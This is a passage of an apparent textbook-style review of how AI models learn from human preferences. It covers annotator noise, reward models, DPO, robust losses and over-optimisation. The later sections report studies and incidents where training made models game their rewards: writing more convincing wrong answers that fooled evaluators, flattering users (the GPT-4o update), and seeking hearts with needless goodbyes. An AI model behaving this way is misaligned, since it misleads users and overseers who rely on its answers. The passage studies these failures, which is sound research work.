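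The paper reports that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In the simulation described in the appendix, a panel of five labelled a prompt harmful if most members scored it above 50. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure may come from adding these together, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7%. The team reports no comparison with randomly chosen halves, so it is unclear how many of these borderline verdicts would have flipped anyway. The team also says it is an open question whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

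### Does averaging recover what people want?

Developers usually combine labels by averaging or majority vote and train on the result as if it were what people want. Ghafouri and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this practice:

1. Each annotator has a preference about the outputs.
2. The annotation task captures that preference.
3. Where annotators differ, the differences are noise, and combining the labels removes it.

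Averaging, like majority vote, works well when errors are independent. The average of 25 ratings typically has an error a fifth as large as a single rating's.

The greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 is a counterexample to the first premise. Averaging can still identify the preferred answer when some annotators choose at random, because their votes shrink the majority without reversing it. If 30% choose at random and the rest prefer answer A by four to one, A still gets 71% of the votes. Somebody who picks A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be reasonable. But averaging fails when people without an opinion all lean the same way. If they tend to pick the longer answer, the model will learn to write longer answers.

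Direct evidence on the first premise is mixed. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how AI should behave. Of these participants, 92% said it still reflected their preferences, but agreeing with one's own statement is an easy test. The participants also talked to four models, then rated and ranked them. The model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. People's general wishes seem more stable than their judgements of particular outputs.

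The reactor prompts are evidence against the second premise. About 90 people rated both versions, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More annotators would not close that gap, because the wording pushed many of them in the same direction. One answer is a richer statistical model of the noise, with separate terms for each annotator's severity, each item and each wording. Ghafouri and colleagues object that extra terms treat all unstable answers as one kind of error, when some contain no information about values and others contain information that depends on the wording.

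Richer models can represent this distinction in principle, for instance by giving each annotator a probability of answering at random, but they cannot estimate the effect of something that never varied in the data. If every annotator sees each item once, in one wording, several explanations fit the scores equally well. Supporters of noise models therefore need the repeats and rewordings as much as their critics do, and a basic version is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that adding 500 repeats to 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would cost $250.

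*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) challenges the third premise. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the comparisons in one dataset and 24% in another, leaving out cases where nobody felt strongly. In the samples of these disagreements that the team read, the most common cause was answer length, which played a part in 38% and 44% of cases, while errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. If half of patients want two sentences about ibuprofen and half want a full explanation, an answer of average length may suit neither group. However, the researchers inferred the causes themselves. They also did not repeat the comparisons, so some of these preferences may have been constructed on the spot.

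The best reply is that people may share enough preferences for averaging to serve most of them. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everybody's pooled PRISM ratings and another that also adapted to each individual. Participants choosing between the opening answers of four models picked the personalised one 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%. After a full conversation, the two models' average ratings differed by about 1.5 points out of 100. This suggests that the typical user loses little from averaging, though the test used a small model and an average can hide a minority whom the pooled model serves badly.

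### Keeping disagreement in the data

Perspectivism is the view that developers should keep conflicting labels when more than one may be legitimate. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that conflicting labels contain information that is lost when they are reduced to one. *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, in which researchers keep every annotator's labels, from a strong one, in which they also use the disagreement to train and evaluate models. The case for perspectivism is strongest for subjective questions. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of perspectivist methods, cites a study in which subjectivity was the main source of disagreement about offensive language.

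The weak version is hard to fault, since anybody can still compute a majority vote later. One option for the strong version is a distributional reward model, which predicts both the average score people will give an answer and how much their scores will vary. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the difference between two answers' scores follows a bell curve, and a difference of less than half a point counts as a tie. Suppose answer A scores one point higher than answer B on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, about 84% of people prefer A and almost nobody prefers B. If it is 2, about 60% prefer A and 23% prefer B. A standard reward model gives one number per answer, so it cannot represent the difference between these two cases.

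In tests on the first dataset, the distributional model and a standard one each picked the preferred answer 66% of the time. The distributional model was better at detecting pairs on which people strongly disagreed, scoring 0.615 against the standard model's 0.458, where guessing gives 0.5. It is still a weak detector, so a developer could use it to pick out comparisons for closer review, but hardly to determine which users prefer which answers.

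Another option is to estimate a separate correct label for each group of annotators. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does this with a model that also estimates how often each annotator answers carelessly. An alternative model, MACE, assumes one correct label for everybody, so it can wrongly rate a dissenting group as poor annotators. In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated with their true competence at 0.81, against 0.58 for MACE.

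Group labels need much more data. With five annotators per item, about a third of items would have nobody from a 20% minority, because 0.8⁵ is 0.33. Developers must also collect personal information and decide which groups matter, and the obvious groups may explain little of the disagreement. In PluriHarms, annotators' demographic and psychological traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead groups annotators by how they label. This avoids collecting personal data, but it can also group people who share a mistake, such as the three annotators who thought ibuprofen was safe with warfarin.

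Keeping every label when annotators disagree can preserve errors as if they were differences in perspective, so it makes sense to check for carelessness and unclear instructions first. The developer also still has to decide how the model should behave. If half of the annotators want the assistant to refuse a request and half want it to help, the model has to do one or the other, and the developer cannot determine from the data whose view should prevail.

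## How a model learns from human preferences

After a developer decides which labels to keep, training uses them to change the model's parameters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT's training method, which combines supervised fine-tuning with RLHF.

### Imitating written answers

OpenAI's contractors wrote demonstrations, or example answers, for about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning makes each demonstration more probable by reducing this loss:

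loss = −log π(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the written answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes y in response to x, and log is the natural logarithm. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

This loss measures how improbable the demonstration is, which is only loosely related to how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a pharmacist writes "do not take ibuprofen until you have asked a pharmacist". A model that favours "consulted" over "asked" can incur as large a loss as one that favours leaving out "not". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to train on preferences, and adds that imitation teaches a model to copy poor demonstrations. If a demonstration contains facts that the model never learned in pretraining, imitating it could also encourage the model to make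 claims without the information to support them.

People don't always prefer the model that imitates human demonstrations most closely. After one pass through the demonstrations, InstructGPT's loss on unseen ones began to rise. Further passes still improved people's ratings of its outputs, so OpenAI trained it for 16 passes.

### Turning comparisons into scores

Recognising the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. Reading the prompt takes time, so developers usually collect several comparisons per prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), annotators picked the best of four outputs. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36.

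The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single score instead of token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these scores to people's choices:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A and B are two answers to prompt x, r(x, A) is the score of answer A, and σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. At a gap of 0, each answer should win half of the comparisons. The higher-scoring answer should win 73% of them at a gap of 1, 88% at a gap of 2 and 98% at a gap of 4.

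Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here y_w is the answer that won the comparison and y_l is the one that lost. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 points higher. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. OpenAI therefore shifted the scores so that the demonstrations averaged 0.

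The reward model gives each answer a single score, so two answers score about the same whether labellers find them equally good or are evenly split between strong preferences for one or the other. Distributional reward models address this problem.

InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by other annotators. Two annotators agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward models predicted a person's choice nearly as well as another person's choice did, though these figures don't measure whether the choices were correct.

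### Optimising against the scores

For the reinforcement learning step, OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels. The quantity that training maximises is the reward model's score minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

R is the reward for answer y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the fixed model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model has become 20 times as likely to write an answer, the logarithm is about 3, so with β = 0.2 the penalty is 0.6 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point.

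Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the model from writing nearly the same thing every time, and it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are more trustworthy.

The value of β determines how strongly the model favours high scores. In theory, the best possible model under this objective is:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

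Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Suppose the medical assistant had only two possible answers to the question about warfarin, started with a 50% chance of writing each, and the accurate one scored 2 points higher. It would end up writing the accurate answer 88% of the time with β = 1, 98% with β = 0.5, and 73% with β = 2.

Even with the penalty, InstructGPT's scores fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing some ordinary pretraining into this step.

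### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It works because the formula for the best model can be rearranged to give the score:

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives:

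loss = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

In effect, the assistant acts as its own reward model. An answer's score is β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed its probability. If training doubles the probability of the winning answer and halves that of the losing one, then with β = 0.5 their scores differ by 0.5 × log 4, or about 0.69, which gives the winning answer a predicted win rate of 67%.

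DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, and Ai2 used it to train Olmo 3 on preference pairs. Its main drawback is that standard DPO uses a fixed set of answers, so the model gets no feedback on the new kinds of answer it starts to write as training changes it.

### What InstructGPT gained

InstructGPT's results established the method, though the model itself is now mainly of historical interest. Annotators preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. Some of that advantage came from the fact that GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, since the figure fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. InstructGPT was also preferred in 73% of comparisons with a model of the same size that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations. This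 comparison is the most useful because it gives an idea of what the preference data added.

The effect of preferences on accuracy is harder to isolate. Ouyang and colleagues found that, on tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT invented facts in 21% of outputs and the original GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT was trained on both demonstrations and preferences, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. The researchers also told annotators to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. InstructGPT still sometimes accepted false premises in questions.

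### Random errors and errors with a direction

Suppose the accurate answer about warfarin really is 2 points better than a wrong one, so it should win 88% of comparisons, and that 20% of all labels are flipped at random. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give the formula for the share that it wins in the recorded labels:

recorded share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Here p is the true share and ε is the probability of a flip. The accurate answer wins 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or 73%, of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1. The reward model therefore ranks the two answers correctly but halves the gap between them. In the two-answer example with β = 1, the assistant would write the accurate answer 73% of the time instead of 88%, and the developer could correct this by halving β.

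Random flips preserve the order of the answers as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels, but they shrink large gaps in score more than small ones. With 20% of labels flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of comparisons, so the fitted gap cannot exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This makes it hard to train the reward model to distinguish a bad answer from a catastrophic one. These calculations assume plenty of labels. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which a 10% increase in flipped labels led to a 30% drop in the trained model's win rate.

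Labelling errors that favour one style can lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above an accurate one. Suppose the wrong answer is warmer in tone in a third of pairs and equally warm in the rest. Annotators make no mistakes on the equally warm pairs but flip 60% of the others, so the overall error rate is still 20%. Where the wrong answer is warmer, the accurate one wins only 0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12, or 42% of the time, and the fitted gap is −0.31. Where the two are equally warm, the gap is still 2. To fit both gaps, a reward model that adds points for accuracy and for warmth must give 2 points for accuracy and 2.31 for warmth.

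More labels would not help, because they would only make the estimate of 2.31 more precise. Reinforcement learning would then encourage warmth in every answer, including those on subjects the annotators never saw. Warmth is also easier to produce than accuracy, so the model may learn it first.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. They asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether other people and the reward model chose the improved version. When the edit made the summary shorter, people chose the improved version 76.4% of the time and the reward model only 62.6%. The model trained with this reward model learned to write longer summaries, but length accounted for only part of its success. After the team controlled for length, people still preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

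Errors that depend on a feature of the items are not always worse than random ones. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on preferences generated by a program, with between 10% and 40% of the labels flipped. Some patterns of error, such as flipping labels mainly when two movements were similar, can be hard to filter out with existing methods. In most settings, a method that did no filtering performed better than one designed to remove random errors. But for a simulated walking robot, errors linked to the force in its joints were easier to filter out than random ones. The damage probably depends on whether the errors give the model an easy way to raise its score, as they do in the warmth example.

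### Labels that contradict the reward

Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) report in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* that human labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of cases in one robotics dataset and 55% in another. This suggests that human preferences can be worse than random, but it is weak evidence about human labels in general because both datasets come from the same simulated task, in which a robotic hand manipulates a pen.

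It is doubtful that the contradictions are just noise, as the team treats them. Random clicking would contradict the reward about half the time, and randomly flipping good labels could never push the rate above 50%. A rate of 60% suggests that, at least in that dataset, people were consistently judging something other than what the reward measures. They may have preferred movements that looked smoother. Somebody wrote the formula for the "true" reward, so people who contradicted it were not necessarily wrong.

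Robots trained on these labels still performed fairly well. Yang and colleagues' method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on the two datasets, and a rival method scored 76.3 and 75.1. These methods also learn from recorded movements, which may have been good enough to make up for misleading labels, so good performance after training does not prove that the preference labels were good. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with the wider benchmark collection, so they ran their main tests elsewhere.

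### Losses that tolerate flipped labels

Developers who expect errors can change the loss so that a single label has less influence. Xu and colleagues compare three versions of DPO that do this:

- Conservative DPO (cDPO) treats every label as partly wrong. With an assumed error rate of 20%, it gives 80% of the weight to the recorded choice and 20% to the opposite one.
- Robust DPO (rDPO) corrects the loss so that, averaged over many random flips, it equals the loss on clean labels.
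- Flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), the team's own method, estimates a separate error rate for each pair from features such as the length of the answers. It then fits the recorded share in the formula above instead of the true one.

The table compares these losses when ε is 0.2. The middle columns give a label's weight, which is how strongly it pushes the model towards the recorded winner, for a label that is already likely under the model and for one that is very unlikely. The last column uses the warfarin example, with a true gap of 2 and random flips.

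| Loss | Weight if the model gives the recorded winner a 90% chance | Weight if it gives a 2% chance | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| cDPO | −0.10 | 0.78 | 0.6 |
| rDPO | 0.43 | 1.31 | 2.0 |
| FA-DPO | 0.07 | 0.06 | 2.0 |

cDPO prevents the model from becoming overconfident, but it shrinks the gap further because the recorded labels already contain the flips. rDPO recovers the true gap on average, at the price of giving a surprising label even more weight than DPO does. FA-DPO almost ignores labels that strongly contradict the model. That is helpful when the label is wrong, but harmful when the model is wrong and the label would have corrected it.

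Xu and colleagues tested the losses on a one-billion-parameter model, flipping labels according to features of the answers. With 40% of labels flipped in one dataset, FA-DPO identified the better answer in 70.8% of clean test pairs, cDPO in 53.9%, DPO in 51.9% and rDPO in 47.7%. An AI judge also compared the models' own answers with those of a model trained only on demonstrations. The models differed less on this measure, with the judge preferring FA-DPO's answers 69.8% of the time and DPO's 64.4%. In a second dataset the difference was much larger, with 78.6% for FA-DPO and 26.9% for DPO.

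These tests favour FA-DPO, because the team generated the flips with the same type of formula that the method uses to detect them. Real errors may not follow such a formula. The proof that FA-DPO quickly learns the error rates also assumes that the model already predicts people's true preferences, which is what the training is supposed to achieve. Developers still need some trusted answers because, as with Dawid–Skene, they cannot tell from the labels alone whether annotators who choose warm but wrong answers are making an error.

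### Optimising a reward model too far

Even with perfect labels, a reward model is only an approximation, and training can exploit its mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage where raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

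Stiennon and colleagues showed the effect with human judges in 2020. They trained several models against an early reward model, with penalties of different strengths, and asked annotators to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually people tended to prefer the summaries it scored lower.

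Measuring this precisely would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, smaller reward models learned from most of them, and the team optimised assistants against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this formula:

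gold score = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score starts at 0. If a were 1 and b were 0.4, the gold score would peak at a KL divergence of about 20 and return to 0 at about 148. The score that training optimises could keep rising as the gold score fell, so a developer who watched only the optimised score would not see the decline.

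Random error in the scores cannot fully explain the fall. Suppose answer quality and the reward model's errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 4 points above average are then, on average, only 2 points above average in quality. Selecting for high scores gives half the expected benefit, but it never makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall requires a different kind of error. The gold model also labelled every pair consistently, so over-optimisation does not depend on careless or conflicting annotators.

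Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, so it worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

The same problem occurs with methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that models trained with these methods improve and then get worse as they move away from their starting point, as measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers. Correcting for answer length did not solve this and may have made it worse, so length is not the only feature that such training exploits.

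A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons on the model's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. This exposes errors that annotators can recognise, but not outputs that mislead them. Ouyang and colleagues describe such a cycle, though most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations.

### What preferences add beside automatic checks

Automatic checks now provide much of the reward in reinforcement learning, which raises the question of whether preference training is still worthwhile. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* argues that RLHF is more than a superficial layer on the base model, citing how far post-training has come. But automatic checks and better demonstrations also contributed a lot to that progress.

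In Ai2's 2025 results for Olmo 3, preference training raised the average benchmark score, while imitating the stronger model's answers lowered it. Preference training therefore added something that demonstrations from the same source did not. Further reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks that programs could check, lowered the score for open-ended chat.

Preference training seems to help most with qualities that no program measures well, such as whether an answer tells a patient the right amount about bleeding. The evidence that human preferences in particular help is weaker, because no person compared the answers in the "Think" model's pairs. To isolate the effect of human comparisons, a developer would have to train the same model three times with the same automatic checks, once with human comparisons, once with AI-generated ones and once with none. Ai2's published results do not include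 this experiment.

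## When people approve wrong answers

Having people compare a model's answers improves its accuracy only if they can tell which answers are right. Annotators without medical training, for instance, may approve an answer that wrongly says ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. Training on their approval can teach a model to write more convincing wrong answers.

### Correctness, approval and reward

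*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness (whether an answer is right) from approval (whether a person who checks the answer accepts it). Training uses a third measure, the reward, which is usually a prediction of approval.

The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people approve, connects approval with correctness:

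approval rate = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Here c is the share of answers that are correct, t is the share of correct answers that people approve, and f is the false acceptance rate. Suppose 60% of the medical assistant's answers are correct, and annotators approve 80% of those and 30% of the wrong ones. They then approve 60% of all answers. If training makes the wrong answers more convincing and f rises to 60%, approval rises to 72%, although the assistant is no more accurate. The share of approved answers that are correct falls from 80% to 67%.

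This can happen without anyone intending it. If annotators tend to approve answers that quote a source, a reward model can learn to favour quotations, just as it can learn to favour warmth. The assistant will then add more quotations, including invented ones, and new annotators with the same habit will approve more of its answers. Such habits seem to get stronger as the work gets harder. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser, and accepted well-written errors as credible.

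When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too far against an early reward model, people disliked the resulting summaries, so a developer could have found the problem by reading a few. This check is much less reliable when the reward model has learned its weakness from people, because the developer may share it.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, using two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. The other wrote Python programs to solve problems that came with 34 tests on average. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem.

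The team trained the reading model in two ways, each with a different reward model. The "task-specific" reward model was trained to imitate people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the "general" one was trained on users' comparisons of two models' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, annotators had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

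Then 35 hired readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, on 250 questions for each task, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
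|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training with the task-specific reward, readers judged answers less accurately than if they had guessed at random. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so the increase cannot come from a change in which questions the model failed. Carelessness is also unlikely to explain it, because readers used their full three minutes for both versions and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

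The annotators' comments suggest how the wrong answers became more convincing. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some arguments switched sides halfway through. After training, the arguments were more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so students relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

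In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and false acceptance increased far less than it had with the original rewards, which suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem. Approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the training did not reward good explanations, so readers often said they were unsure. A developer who measured progress by approval would have underestimated the model's improvement.

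### Faults in the training setup

The results may not generalise, because the models were small even by the standards of 2024 and people given more than three minutes might have caught more errors. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or the annotators' skill. The reward for programming was also weak by design, and a developer who had all 34 tests would use them. But the reward matched the students' verdicts reasonably well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one student and another and 0.49 between the students and true correctness, so it imitates hurried human review fairly well.

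Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before passing it to the model. In a check using GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions were classed as no longer answerable from the shortened stories. The reward models received none of the story. The model usually lacked the information to work out the right answer, and the reward models lacked the information to identify one, so sounding persuasive was almost the only way to improve the score. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

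Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little beyond guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen's team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The second point is somewhat persuasive, because annotators often judge answers they cannot verify. But the readers in the experiment had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate.

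The critics reran one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the measured rise in false acceptance still stands, but their criticism changes how to interpret it. The experiment is good evidence that training on a reward with almost no information about correctness produces more convincing errors. It doesn't show how common this is when annotators can check the facts. For the warfarin question, the experiment is a reasonable model of what might happen if the annotators know nothing about medicines, but a poor one if they are pharmacists.

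### Making errors easier to spot

Rewarding models only for correct answers can also make their remaining errors harder to detect. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images, then showed ten people descriptions that contained errors. People caught 70.0% of the errors made by one model before training, but 60.0% after training that rewarded accuracy alone.

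This doesn't necessarily mean the model learned to persuade. Training may remove obvious errors first, such as calling a cloudy sky clear, and leave subtle ones, such as naming the wrong type of hat. Unlike Wen and colleagues, the team did not restrict the comparison to questions both versions got wrong.

The team's own method penalises an error more heavily if people tend to miss it. Volunteers first checked statements about images, five people to each, with a limit of 20 seconds. If a is the share who judged a statement correctly, the reward for the related question is:

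reward = 1 if the answer is correct, and −k(1 − a) if it is wrong

The program raises k when the average weighted error is above a set limit and lowers it when the error is below the limit. A mistake that four in five people miss is penalised four times as heavily as one that one in five miss. With this reward, people caught 77.2% of the model's errors.

The number of errors people miss depends on how many the model makes as well as how easy they are to spot. The model's accuracy on the team's test questions was 60.7% before training, 77.3% after accuracy-only training and 79.0% with the new method. If the detection rates for descriptions also applied to these questions, people would miss about 118 errors per 1,000 answers before training, 91 after accuracy-only training and 48 with the new method. People would miss fewer errors after accuracy-only training than before it, even though they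 would detect a smaller share, because the model would make fewer errors.

These are rough figures from a small study. The detection rates come only from incorrect descriptions, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study would be more convincing if it also reported how often people rejected correct descriptions.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true. If the patient writes "ibuprofen is fine with warfarin, isn't it?", a sycophantic assistant says yes. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training an assistant to score well on models of those preferences sometimes made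 it more agreeable at the expense of truthfulness.

Sycophancy also makes it harder to check an answer by questioning the model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that RLHF teaches models to treat a request to reconsider as evidence that the first answer was wrong. A model may then agree with a person who is mistaken. The researchers could not look inside the models to confirm this explanation, but it is a good reason not to assume that a changed answer is a correction.

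Users' ratings are an especially risky source of reward. They are plentiful and come from the people the product is for, but users often ask a question because they don't know the answer. They also rate the reply before they find out whether the advice was good.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested such a reward on Meta's chatbot, where users mark about one message in a thousand with a heart. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then added its score to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

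A small weight on hearts raised their rate by 9.7% in live tests and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%. Three times that weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The chatbot became more cheerful. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so it also started saying goodbye when there was no reason to, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. A tendency to cheerfully call dangerous medicines safe would be much harder to find in the same data than these goodbyes.

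### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

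The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the problem. This is the company's early assessment rather than the result of a controlled experiment, so how much the ratings contributed is uncertain.

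The reasons OpenAI missed the problem before release are clearer. The new version did well on standard tests, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

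The trial was weak evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the model then scores well in a trial based on those ratings. The testers' doubts were vague and hard to weigh against numbers from many users, but they were valuable because the testers judged the model in a different way.

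OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, but it didn't promise to stop using ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, who thinks that including thumbs-up data at all is risky. A sensible compromise would be to use ratings to find conversations that need expert review, particularly those with a thumbs-down, which OpenAI says usually means that something went wrong. The experts' labels, rather than the ratings, would then determine the reward.

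### More time and sources to check

The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had only three minutes for a long passage. Giving people more time and something to check answers against may not be enough if they lack the knowledge to use it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that the model was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes.

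GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After about 16 hours of research each, participants were right on 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for one's existing beliefs. A non-expert who doesn't know which fact would prove an answer wrong is unlikely to find it by accident.

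The result applies to non-experts and difficult questions, and it doesn't show that time and sources are generally useless. A non-expert can look up the answer to the question about warfarin in a drug reference, while a question about surgery may require several pieces of specialist knowledge.

### Critiques and smaller questions

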